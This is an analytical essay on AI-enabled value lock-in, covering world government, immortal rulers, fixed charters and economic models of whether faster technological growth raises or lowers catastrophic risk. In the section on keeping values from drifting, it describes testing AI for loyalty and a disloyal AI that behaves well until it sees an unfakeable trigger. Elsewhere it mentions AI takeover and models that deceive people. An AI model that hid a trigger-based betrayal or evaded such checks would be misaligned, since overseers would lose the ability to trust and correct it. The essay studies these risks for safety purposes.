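A world government would have no foreign enemies to invade it. It would also have no richer neighbours to make its officials doubt the system. According to Caplan, Soviet party members came to doubt theirs when they saw how much better people lived in the West. Nobody has established a world government, but Finnveden and colleagues consider this weak evidence about the future because the technology to run one is recent.

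Succession would no longer be a problem if AI systems held the important posts. They do not age, and if the government kept copies in many places, no accident or assassin could destroy them all.

When new technologies have changed who rules, the competing groups have mostly been fairly evenly matched. Finnveden and colleagues find it implausible that any invention would let a powerless faction defeat an institution that already controlled most of the world's wealth and weapons.

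Some rebellions succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside, as happened in Madagascar in 2025, but an army of loyal machines would do neither. Other rebels have beaten regimes whose forces stayed loyal, but they needed strength comparable to the regime's, and the charter's government could make sure nobody had it.

### Storing a goal and copying it without mistakes

Founders have always had trouble telling later generations exactly what they meant. The Bible still influences billions of people, but nobody can ask its writers about a moral problem that a new technology has created. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that future founders could leave behind a mind that answers questions. It might be a whole-brain emulation, which is a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain, or an AGI that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length and kept a huge record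 of their views. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

A digital mind is a very long string of numbers, and faulty hardware could change some of them. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two copies err, which has a probability of

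3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

Each additional pair of copies reduces the chance of a mistake by a factor of roughly thirty. The benefit largely disappears if the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

| Copies voting | All errors independent | One error in ten shared by every copy | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 1% |
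| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10% | 1% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 0.10% | 1% |

With independent errors, five copies would make about ten wrong decisions in a million votes, and nine copies would have about a 1% chance of making even one. A small increase in hardware can therefore offset an enormous increase in the number of operations. Engineers also have error-correcting codes that are much more efficient than plain copying.

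It is fair to assume that copies fail independently when the cause is a small hardware fault, but not when it is a larger accident. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. Finnveden and colleagues would deal with this by spreading copies across the Earth, and eventually across space, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

Spreading copies of an AI across many planets does not correct a flaw that the original already had. If the original misunderstood the word "adult", every copy would too. Using several different AI designs should help, but Davey and colleagues found similarities between different models' answers, which suggests that even different designs may share many mistakes.

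The institution can remain stable even if every copy of the AI has the same flaw. If the AI misreads the charter in the same way from the first day, it could enforce the wrong rule for a million years, locking in something the founders did not want. A flaw is more likely to end the institution if it has no effect until some unusual event triggers it in every copy at once.

### Keeping values from drifting

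Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but an AI that is running correctly can still learn something that changes its values. An AI that governs a changing world has to keep learning, and Finnveden and colleagues do not assume that its goals will be kept separate from what it learns. Human values seem to be a tangle of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and an AGI's values might be similar.

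The hardest cases may arise when the concepts behind a goal no longer fit the world. Suppose that, 500 years after the charter was written, people can make digital copies of themselves. If each copy counts as an adult, a rich candidate could win an election by making a billion copies of himself. If copies do not count, the government may be denying the vote to most of the people in existence. The founders never considered the question, so an AI could change what the charter means in practice even while sincerely trying to apply it.

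Finnveden and colleagues suggest deciding such cases by restarting the original AI, exactly as the founders left it. It would have had no chance to drift, but it would need to learn about the new world before it could judge, and whoever briefed it might influence the result. The institution could therefore restart many copies, present the facts and arguments to them in different orders, and let some of them advise on how to brief the others. It would be a sign of trouble if the verdict depended on the order of the arguments, or if a copy that knew less heard a fair summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning and concluded that the other had broken a rule the founders never wanted broken.

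The institution could not restart every AI every morning, because some jobs require years of experience. An AI engineer might instead need approval for each new design from copies of itself that had spent much less time on the project. The copies might not understand every detail, but they could stop anything obviously catastrophic.

The institution could also test its AI systems for loyalty by placing them in simulated crises, holding thousands of conversations with separate copies, and examining their internal computations. A disloyal AI might still behave well until it saw a signal that the testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. The testers could catch this only by understanding the AI's internal workings, or by supervising it closely whenever something unprecedented happened.

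If all this failed, an institution could avoid the arguments that caused trouble. It could ban some areas of philosophy, or stop technological progress altogether so that few unfamiliar questions arose. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values could survive if nobody could examine it. But a civilisation that stopped progress before learning to settle other planets would eventually die with the Earth.

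Some of these methods would be seriously unethical if the AI systems had experiences that mattered morally. Creating a mind, interrogating it and resetting it thousands of times might be a terrible way to treat it. This concern could deter conscientious founders, but probably not ruthless ones.

### Keeping rivals weak

Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts out with overwhelming economic and military superiority, which it might gain through a head start in AI or by agreement. To stay dominant, it would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a comparable army, and from founding independent space colonies that could later threaten it.

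The most extreme method would be to assign one loyal AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, depending on the estimate. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take 8 to 26 years and cut the cost to about 7% of the world's 2022 output.

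The government might not need to watch people so closely. Today's dictators censor ideas partly because soldiers and officials might come to believe them. A government whose AI systems were reliably loyal could let people criticise it freely, since they could not overthrow it. It could also keep holding elections. In the charter example, people could vote out every politician but could not stage a coup or abolish voting. People might therefore have considerable personal freedom, even though one important feature of the future was fixed.

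Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about computer security. Today, a hacker who breaks into one government's systems doesn't affect those of other governments, but a flaw in a single world government's software might let an attacker disable it everywhere.

Natural disasters seem less dangerous. Toby Ord estimates that they have about a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century. If that risk never changed, the chance of such a disaster within a million years would be 63%. Machines would be safer than people, since they do not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked out the Sun.

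### Rulers who do not die

A ruler could also stay in charge instead of leaving everything to an AI. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that prevented ageing would be a less exotic way to keep the same person in power.

Experts disagree about how much longer dictators would rule if they did not age. In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) report Caplan's view that an immortal Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia. Sandberg disagreed, estimating that rulers who did not age would stay in power four years longer. He used data on political leaders, in which authoritarian rulers lasted about 12 years on average. He said few of them die at home in bed because the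 ambitious people around them usually remove them first.

Regimes also tend to survive a ruler's natural death. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime was still in place through the following year. After coups, civil wars and other kinds of exit, the figure was 43%, as ScienceBlog reported. The difference is partly because rulers who die in office usually lead secure regimes. A regime can also survive while its policies change enormously, as China's did after Mao Zedong died in 1976.

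Sandberg's estimate is good evidence that a cure for ageing would not, by itself, make the average dictatorship last for centuries, but it is much weaker evidence about a ruler who also had an army of loyal machines. If the risks were constant, an average of 12 years in power would mean an 8.3% yearly risk of losing it, and the 16-year average without ageing would mean a 6.25% risk. Ageing would then account for about 2 percentage points of the yearly risk and everything else for about 6. Removing everything except ageing would raise the average to 48 years, and removing ageing as well would leave nothing to end the ruler's time in office. The real risk from ageing rises with age, so these figures are rough, but they show why the two technologies would be far more dangerous together than either alone.

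An average can also hide a few extreme cases. If one dictator in 250 ruled for an extra thousand years and the other 249 gained nothing, the average would rise by only four years. Sandberg's data cannot rule out such a case, because they come from a world in which no ruler could live that long.

Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo notes that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Possible reasons include better medicine and better methods of holding on to power.

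Sandberg was more worried about ageless professors than ageless dictators, and he suggested term limits as a remedy. Term limits work only if the person in office cannot abolish them. *Render Unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, a study of world leaders, finds that authoritarians who changed their constitutions more than once stayed in power ten years longer on average, and that removing term limits was associated with an over 40% lower risk of losing office. Leaders strong enough to rewrite a constitution were probably more secure to begin with, so the reforms may not explain the whole difference.

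### Successors designed to agree

People who accept death could still pass on their values by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that new scientific ideas win because their opponents die and a new generation grows up used to them. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on children who do not simply copy their parents. If every parent made sure that their children shared the conventional morality of the time, a society's values might never change again, even without a dictator or anyone planning it.

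People might also make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who makes himself certain of his faith, so that no evidence could change his mind. A political extremist might do the same to prove her loyalty to a party, and ordinary people might face social pressure to make themselves permanently disgusted by views their community rejects. Some changes would leave a person with no reason to undo them. For example, someone might make himself want to obey a particular teacher and also want to keep that desire.

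Self-modification would increase personal freedom by letting people decide what kind of person to be. Its effect on long-run options would depend on who used it. A few million zealots who made themselves unable to change their minds would matter little in a world where other people held most of the power, but rulers who did the same and expected to live for thousands of years could settle their society's future.

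### Lasting defences and the end of invention

Lock-in could happen without a world government if countries could always defend themselves. Castles and trenches favored defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them, but MacAskill thinks a future defensive advantage might last. The world might still contain many kinds of societies, but conquest would no longer replace one kind with another.

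Countries could also use AGI to make treaties permanent. Two rivals could build all their military and police machines to enforce an agreement, if each could inspect the other's AI systems and confirm what they would do. This might solve a problem that Patell and Guest (2026) describe in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. A peaceful government may make such a promise sincerely, but its successor, or the same leaders once they have more power, may want something different. The machines would enforce the treaty whoever won the next election, but they would also enforce an unfair treaty long after both populations wanted to change it.

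At technological maturity, no further inventions would upset any of these arrangements. Finnveden and colleagues use the term to mean that nothing new could cause a large shift in power, though people might go on inventing things such as better furniture. MacAskill adds that very capable AI would help rulers foresee floods, epidemics and the consequences of their own decisions, so fewer regimes would fall through bad luck or incompetence.

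Finnveden and colleagues think values might stabilise without much deliberate effort if major inventions had ended, people no longer died of old age, anyone could cheaply build AI with any goal, and such AI systems were equally effective whatever their goals. No set of values would then have a competitive advantage over the others, and there would be no new generation to reconsider them. Nobody knows whether technology has such an end point, or how long it would take to reach.

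### Could anyone build such an institution?

Finnveden and colleagues consider it well established that AGI could preserve information and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less sure that AI could keep pursuing the right goal. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot show they have found every possible source of drift.

Their confidence also depends on how long the stability must last. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a completely stagnant society would be enough. A trillion years would require space travel, some luck with physics and no interference from aliens. Aliens aside, they think a society that stable is more likely than not to be possible, and say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. All of these judgements are about what people could do if they tried hard enough,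 not whether anyone will.

The economist Robin Hanson has questioned whether such stability is possible. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that living forever does not prevent change. Firms, cities and nations can outlast any of their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age either, but programmers say it "rots" when it stops working because the systems around it have changed.

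The comparison with firms is a weak objection, because no firm can restart its founder and ask for a ruling. Software rot is a better one. An AI judge that has not changed for a thousand years may be badly suited to a world that has, and each update that helps it cope could also alter its values. An institution could avoid this problem by stopping the world from changing, but it would give up most of the benefits of progress. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger against a dynamic civilisation with fixed values than against a stagnant one.

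A more immediate problem is that developers do not know how to give an AI exactly the goals they intend. According to Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from how it was trained. An institution that lasted a million years would spend nearly all its existence in circumstances its founders had never tested. Christiano's doubts about controlling superintelligence suggest that the problem was still open in 2026.

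Finnveden and colleagues reply that lock-in requires solving only a simpler version of the problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, whereas Christiano was discussing systems far more capable than humans. A dominant institution could also ban competing AI, which would give it time to use slow and expensive methods of checking its own. Founders might accept an AI that mostly shared their values, since the alternative is to trust an endless series of human successors who may not share them.

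This reply is reasonable about what people could eventually achieve, but the institution would have to become dominant before it could take its time. If developers released powerful AI before they could control it, AI systems might take over first and could then lock in goals that nobody had chosen. The difficulty of controlling AI therefore makes it less likely that a dictator or a charter could last forever, but it does not make humanity's options much more likely to stay open.

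Moral reflection could limit which goals an institution can keep. Perhaps any society that thinks carefully about ethics for long enough will reach roughly the same conclusions, whatever it believed at first. Finnveden and colleagues accept that, if so, founders could not both choose freely among many different values and let their institution pursue philosophy without restriction. An institution could hold on to unusual values only by refusing to investigate some questions, which a tyrant could still choose to do.

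### Would anyone build it?

Even if such an institution is possible, nobody may ever be in a position to create one. Hanson thinks it is easy to imagine many immortal beings continuing to compete with one another. In his view, MacAskill's scenario requires one AI to leap suddenly far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Patell and Guest also doubt that AI would give one country a decisive and lasting advantage. That country would have to reduce the damage from its enemies' nuclear weapons to a tolerable level, which would be technically very hard. Rivals might also catch up, or start a war before the leader became too strong.

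These are good reasons to doubt that one state will conquer the rest, but they do not rule out an institution that the major powers create together. Nuclear weapons may even give those powers a reason to create one, since they might all want a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation. Agreement would still be hard to reach, and Finnveden and colleagues expect this to be a much larger obstacle than cost.

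Hanson also argues in *AI is Acceleration* that descendants have consistently changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and have eventually become powerful enough to win most conflicts with them. He sees AI systems as humanity's descendants and expects them to do the same, unless ancestors acquire "unprecedented powers" over them. Finnveden and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, because they think AGI would provide those powers.

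Hanson argues that competition will shape future values more than any founder will. He thinks family life, friendship and government have drifted into habits that do not help societies survive, because cultures now vary less and face less pressure to drop bad habits. He expects competition will eventually force them to become useful again. Rivals would endanger a locked-in institution with badly adapted values, unless it had already eliminated them. Competition could also lead to a kind of lock-in if one set of values proved fittest everywhere and the others died out.

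Hanson's most important warning is that attempts to prevent bad lock-in could cause it. MacAskill has suggested that humanity might spend centuries in a "long reflection", debating how to live before it does anything irreversible. Somebody would have to hold back competition in the meantime, and Hanson thinks an authority strong enough to do that could easily become a permanent power. He also doubts that deliberation has done much to change values in the past. The danger would be smaller if several independent bodies shared the job, but they would find it harder to stop anyone from racing ahead.

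Finnveden and colleagues think founders could build a lasting institution without wanting permanence from the start. If AGI packed centuries of upheaval into one lifetime, leaders could want a much more stable world just to survive to old age. They might therefore build central enforcement and constant checks on AI, and later find that making the arrangement last a thousand times longer took very little extra effort.

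## Whether speed shortens or worsens a dangerous period

If a permanent regime could arise at any time during a period of upheaval, getting through the period faster would leave less time for one to arise, but also less time for people to prevent it. Economists have studied this trade-off most carefully for human extinction, and their models need some changes to apply to lock-in.

### State risks and step risks

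In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, so it grows with the time spent there. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example that, if nobody can deflect asteroids, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Before the first atomic test, physicists considered a step risk, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The risk of nuclear war since then has been a state risk.

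Suppose, using invented numbers, that civilisation has to take ten dangerous steps, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, and faces a background risk of 0.2% a year until it finishes them.

| Path | Risk per step | Years taken | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2% | 100 | 33% |
| Fast | 2% | 10 | 20% |
| Fast, with haste doubling the risk per step | 4% | 10 | 35% |
| No steps at all | – | 100 | 18% |
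| No steps at all | – | 1,000 | 86% |

Moving faster helps if each step stays as safe as before, but the advantage disappears once haste raises the risk per step to about 3.75%. Taking no steps is safest over a century but very dangerous over a millennium, because the background risk never ends.

Faster progress could make each step riskier by leaving less time to prepare. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that delaying superintelligence would give researchers longer to learn how to control it, but would leave humanity exposed to other dangers in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that people learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting, and that holding back now lets them stop later if they learn that it is too dangerous. Speed need not reduce safety, though. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn,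 2026) models rival AI companies and finds that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but raises the risk of catastrophe on one side of a cut-off and lowers it on the other.

### Why richer societies might become safer

The most detailed argument that speed reduces danger comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The total risk, *X*, adds up the danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

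*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (speed of progress at *A*) d*A*

chance of survival = e<sup>−*X*</sup>

Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so halves *X*. If *X* falls from 1 to 0.5, the chance of survival rises from 37% to 61%. If advanced technology never becomes safe enough for *X* to be finite, catastrophe is certain at any speed. In these examples, acceleration therefore either helps or makes no difference, whereas stopping for good makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

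This model gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer. Their second model provides one by letting society pay for safety:

consumption = *A* · *x*

δ = δ̄ · *A*<sup>α</sup> · *x*<sup>β</sup>

Here *x* is the share of potential output that people consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous production method or paying for systems that detect epidemics early. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger, α sets how quickly technology raises it, and β sets how strongly sacrifices reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent every gain on safety would become safer. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the danger and halving *x* cuts it by three-quarters.

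Rich societies choose a lower *x* because extra consumption matters less to them and they have a more valuable future to protect. In the model, γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When γ is 1.5, doubling people's consumption makes giving up 1% of it about 29% less painful. A poor society therefore accepts new dangers and spends nothing on safety. Beyond a certain level of wealth, it sacrifices more and more for safety, and the danger starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

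Their simulation starts in 1949 with technology growing at 2% a year. The yearly risk reaches 0.1% in about 2024 and starts falling around 2049, leaving a 65% chance of surviving from 2024 onwards. They chose the constants partly to produce the 0.1% risk in 2024, so it is an assumption. A ten-year jump in technology in 2024 would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Acceleration lowers the total risk in two ways. It shortens the time at each level of danger, and it leads society to spend more on safety in advance because society expects a richer future. But the model's results depend heavily on γ. If γ is 1 or less, even the best policy reduces the danger too slowly, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence that γ is above 1.

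### When faster growth adds danger

For step risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress to the equation:

δ = δ̄ · *A*<sup>α</sup> · (speed of progress)<sup>ζ</sup> · *x*<sup>β</sup>

If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the danger per year but halves the number of years, so the total danger stays the same. Greater speed lowers the total if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. In the ten-step illustration, going ten times as fast doubled the risk per step, which corresponds to a ζ of about 1.3.

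Those results hold if society does not change its safety policy. If society responds in the best way and is already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. This limit is so high partly because, in the model, safety measures protect against many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases does work like that, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their equation exaggerates this benefit.

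In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on that version, goes further, calling speed "the only instrument that compresses exposure". But it also quotes a passage from the paper saying that faster growth increases step risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, there may be a safest speed, beyond which faster growth adds danger.

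The argument also depends on everything relevant to safety speeding up together. If safety measures instead improve only with time *t*, regardless of how fast technology grows, the risk at each moment could be δ = *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>0.5</sup>, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>1.5</sup>, the total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Courts and legislatures with fixed timetables are closer to this example than to one in which safety improves as fast as technology.

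Governments may also fail to buy safety as they get richer. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous weapons however rich countries become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly warns that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an early version of the model for assuming that consumption causes the danger when technology is the more likely cause, according to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*. The newer equations fix this by making danger depend on technology, but they still don't address rivalry, because they assume that a single planner chooses how much safety everyone buys.

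### How much danger is growth worth?

A society might reasonably accept some extra danger in return for wealth or longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies this trade-off for AI. In a simple version, AI makes the economy grow at a rate *g* but carries a yearly extinction risk of δ, and society decides how long to run it. If there is no other growth and people do not discount the future, they should stop when

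value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = *g* ÷ δ

Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1%, and people initially value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. They should stop using AI when they value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

| γ (how fast extra consumption loses value) | Time to run the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
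|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 | 2% |

If the yearly risk were above about 1.7%, they should never start, whatever the value of γ. When γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven. Longer lives would justify more risk. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years, a person maximising their own expected lifespan would accept a risk of up to 50%.

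These cut-offs are more about how far to take a dangerous technology than how fast to develop it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Jones in effect sets ζ to 1, so the speed of progress before the stopping point does not affect the total risk.

The best speed depends on how quickly waiting makes superintelligence safer to build. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarises a model by Binder in which the best time to build it is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success falls to the annual risk from other dangers. Suppose building superintelligence today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, research halves that chance every ten years, and other dangers pose a 0.2% annual risk to civilisation. The best time to build it is then about 28 years from now, when the chance of it killing everyone has fallen to roughly 3%.

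Bostrom gets much shorter delays because he counts only the interests of people alive today, whose main background risk is ordinary death. He assumes they have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence succeeded. On those assumptions, building it immediately would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of universal death was below 97%. In the example with a 20% risk, they would do best not to wait at all. The same facts can therefore support a delay of 28 years or none, depending on whether future generations count. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, so his result has little bearing on long-run options.

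### Bringing progress forward or changing where it leads

*On the value of advancing progress* (Ord, 2024) argues that even when progress improves lives, having it earlier may not improve the future as a whole. Whether it does depends on whether humanity's end also comes sooner. Suppose a year of life today is worth 1 and a year in the far better world just before the end is worth 10. If everything jumps a year ahead, humanity skips a year worth 1. If an asteroid ends history on a fixed date, humanity also gains an extra year worth 10, for a net gain of 9. But if the jump also brings the end forward by a year, humanity gains no extra year and is worse off by 1.

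Ord thinks the usual case for advancing progress across the board is undermined because nobody knows how humanity will end. He suggests either learning more about how progress affects extinction or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, which would change where humanity is going as well as when it arrives.

Lock-in makes this choice more pressing. If a constitution will become permanent when AGI arrives, bringing AGI forward by twenty years also brings forward the deadline for agreeing on it. People would lose nothing if moral and political debate also reached the same point twenty years sooner, but if only the technology sped up, they would have twenty fewer years to notice their mistakes.

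### Applying the models to lock-in

Trammell and Aschenbrenner define existential catastrophe to include any permanent loss of welfare as complete as extinction. This covers the worst kind of lock-in, which Ord calls a "world in chains" and Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* describes as a global totalitarian regime that nobody can resist, but not a comfortable society with a constitution nobody can amend. To include milder cases, the hazard rate δ would have to become the rate of entry into lock-in.

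Their case against stopping technological progress is weaker for lock-in than for extinction. Nuclear weapons already exist, so waiting at today's level of technology carries a yearly risk of catastrophe. But if Finnveden and colleagues are right that AGI would remove the usual causes of collapse, a regime that took over the world without AGI would probably still fall eventually. Time spent at today's level of technology may therefore add little risk of permanent rule, so shortening that time would do little to reduce the risk.

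In the extinction model, a society that gets through the dangerous period reaches a world that keeps getting safer. Technological maturity might also bring safety from lock-in if free institutions had become secure by then, but it would protect tyrannies just as well. Reaching maturity sooner therefore helps only if a society has good institutions when it gets there.

#### Safety measures that can also control people

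In the extinction model, spending more on safety reduces danger, and the only downside is lower consumption. But some safety measures would also make lock-in more likely. Bostrom has argued that if an invention let small groups destroy civilisation, every state might need a system for "continuous surveillance and control of its citizens". *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that this reasoning lets a small chance of disaster outweigh the whole case for political liberty.

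Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, the yearly risk of lock-in is 0.01%, and each layer of surveillance halves the extinction risk but doubles the lock-in risk.

| Layers of surveillance | Extinction | Lock-in | Combined yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.025% | 0.04% | 0.065% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 0.08% | 0.093% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.32% | 0.32% |

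A planner who worried only about extinction would keep adding layers well past the number that minimises the combined risk of extinction and lock-in. Even with two layers, the best choice, there is a 48% chance of one or the other within 1,000 years. The combined risk never falls towards zero, as it does at the end of the Kuznets curve.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that growth makes the world safer in their model largely because it brings "severe" regulation sooner. In their simulation, the share of potential output that people consume falls in the long run by about 1.2% a year, or 70% a century. Nearly all potential output eventually goes to safety. If one agency directed most of that effort, it would be very well placed to keep power.

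The problem depends on what kind of safety people buy. If they spent the same wealth mainly on the kind of defences Buterin favours, such as vaccines and air filters, they could reduce the risk of extinction without raising the risk of lock-in.

#### Rulers can buy safety too

The wealth effect also applies to people who want to stay in power. A rich ruler gives up little by spending another tenth of his income on guards, monitoring and loyal machines, and he has more to lose if he is overthrown. The cost of this protection may also shrink relative to the economy. If computing became a hundred times cheaper while the economy grew tenfold, Finnveden and colleagues' AI watcher for every person would cost 0.7% of the world's output.

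Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations for civilisation's risk of catastrophe can also describe a ruler's risk of losing power. In the long run of their simulation, the yearly risk shrinks at one-fifth of the rate at which technology grows. Suppose a dictator starts with a 5.7% yearly risk of losing power, the average for the richer dictatorships in Przeworski and Limongi's data, and that risk shrinks in the same way. If technology grows at 2% a year, his regime has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting forever. At 20% a year, it has a 24% chance. Growth could not continue at 20% forever, but the regime would face most of its risk in the first few decades.

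This calculation is only an illustration, since it assumes that rulers can buy security as effectively as societies buy protection from catastrophe. Their opponents would also be getting richer, and a free society could spend its wealth on independent courts, election monitoring and defences against coups. Still, the mechanism by which growth makes a wise planner's world safer could also make a dictatorship permanent. Acceleration would tend to protect whoever controlled the spending when it began, much as growth tended to protect existing governments of both kinds in Przeworski and Limongi's data.

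### What would settle the question

The yearly chance of lock-in if technology stood still determines how much risk speed could avoid, so it is the first thing to measure. In the ten-step illustration, where this background risk was 0.2% a year, speed helped unless haste nearly doubled the risk per step. At 0.02% a year, raising the risk per step from 2% to 2.2% would cancel the benefit.

Researchers would also need to know how the risk per step changes with speed, which is the ζ in the equation for step risks. They might get a rough idea from history by comparing rapid and gradual introductions of powerful technologies and counting how often governments gained emergency powers and kept them. They would also need to know how new technology changes the exit rate, which the Chinese evidence on facial recognition does not show.

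Finally, somebody would have to measure how much protection extra time provides. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of AI safety research removes. In Gan's scenario, which uses a forecasting group's judgements, a lab must halve the danger of its final model almost six times to meet a limit on monthly risk. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety research, so the whole task takes about 17 months. The lab cannot meet both the risk limit and a 30-month deadline if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

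For lock-in, the equivalent would be how much an independent court or an expiry date on emergency powers lowers the chance of permanent rule. Researchers can observe whether such safeguards help remove a leader within a few years. It is much harder to infer from this how they would affect a regime able to last thousands of years, since no such regime has existed.

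## Slowing or stopping AI development

Slowing AI development is the most direct way to give courts, voters and safety researchers more time. By the end of 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for limits on AI progress, and the UN's secretary-general wanted a global framework for its risks. But a slowdown is also a use of power, because somebody has to decide when it starts, check that others obey it and agree to end it. It can therefore close long-run options as well as keep them open.

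### What people could do with more time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He thinks an extra year or two of research on controlling AI, before models reach critical abilities, could greatly reduce the danger.

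More time could also let more people take part in decisions about AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at a summit there in November 2026 that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed regional pools of computer chips that poorer countries could share. If the main decisions come before these countries have any AI capacity, a few governments and companies will make them alone. Treaties also need some stability, because a government cannot judge whether an agreement is worth keeping if next year's inventions may change what it would gain by cheating.

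Ord's *The Precipice* proposes a much longer delay, but only for the largest decisions. Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a level that is low and stays low. It would then begin what Ord calls the long reflection, a period for working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Most people could carry on with ordinary life, and technology could still advance quite fast, provided that nobody launched spacecraft to claim other star systems or set up a government that later generations could not remove. Preventing those things would require a strong authority, which is why Hanson thinks the delay itself could become permanent.

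MacAskill's "viatopia" is an intermediate state of society, rather than a period of debate, from which people are likely to reach one of the best futures, whatever those turn out to be. Unlike a utopia, it does not require its founders to agree on what the best society is. It would presumably need a low risk of catastrophe, widely shared power and open argument. A fast-changing society could meet those conditions, while a stagnant one under a single party would not.

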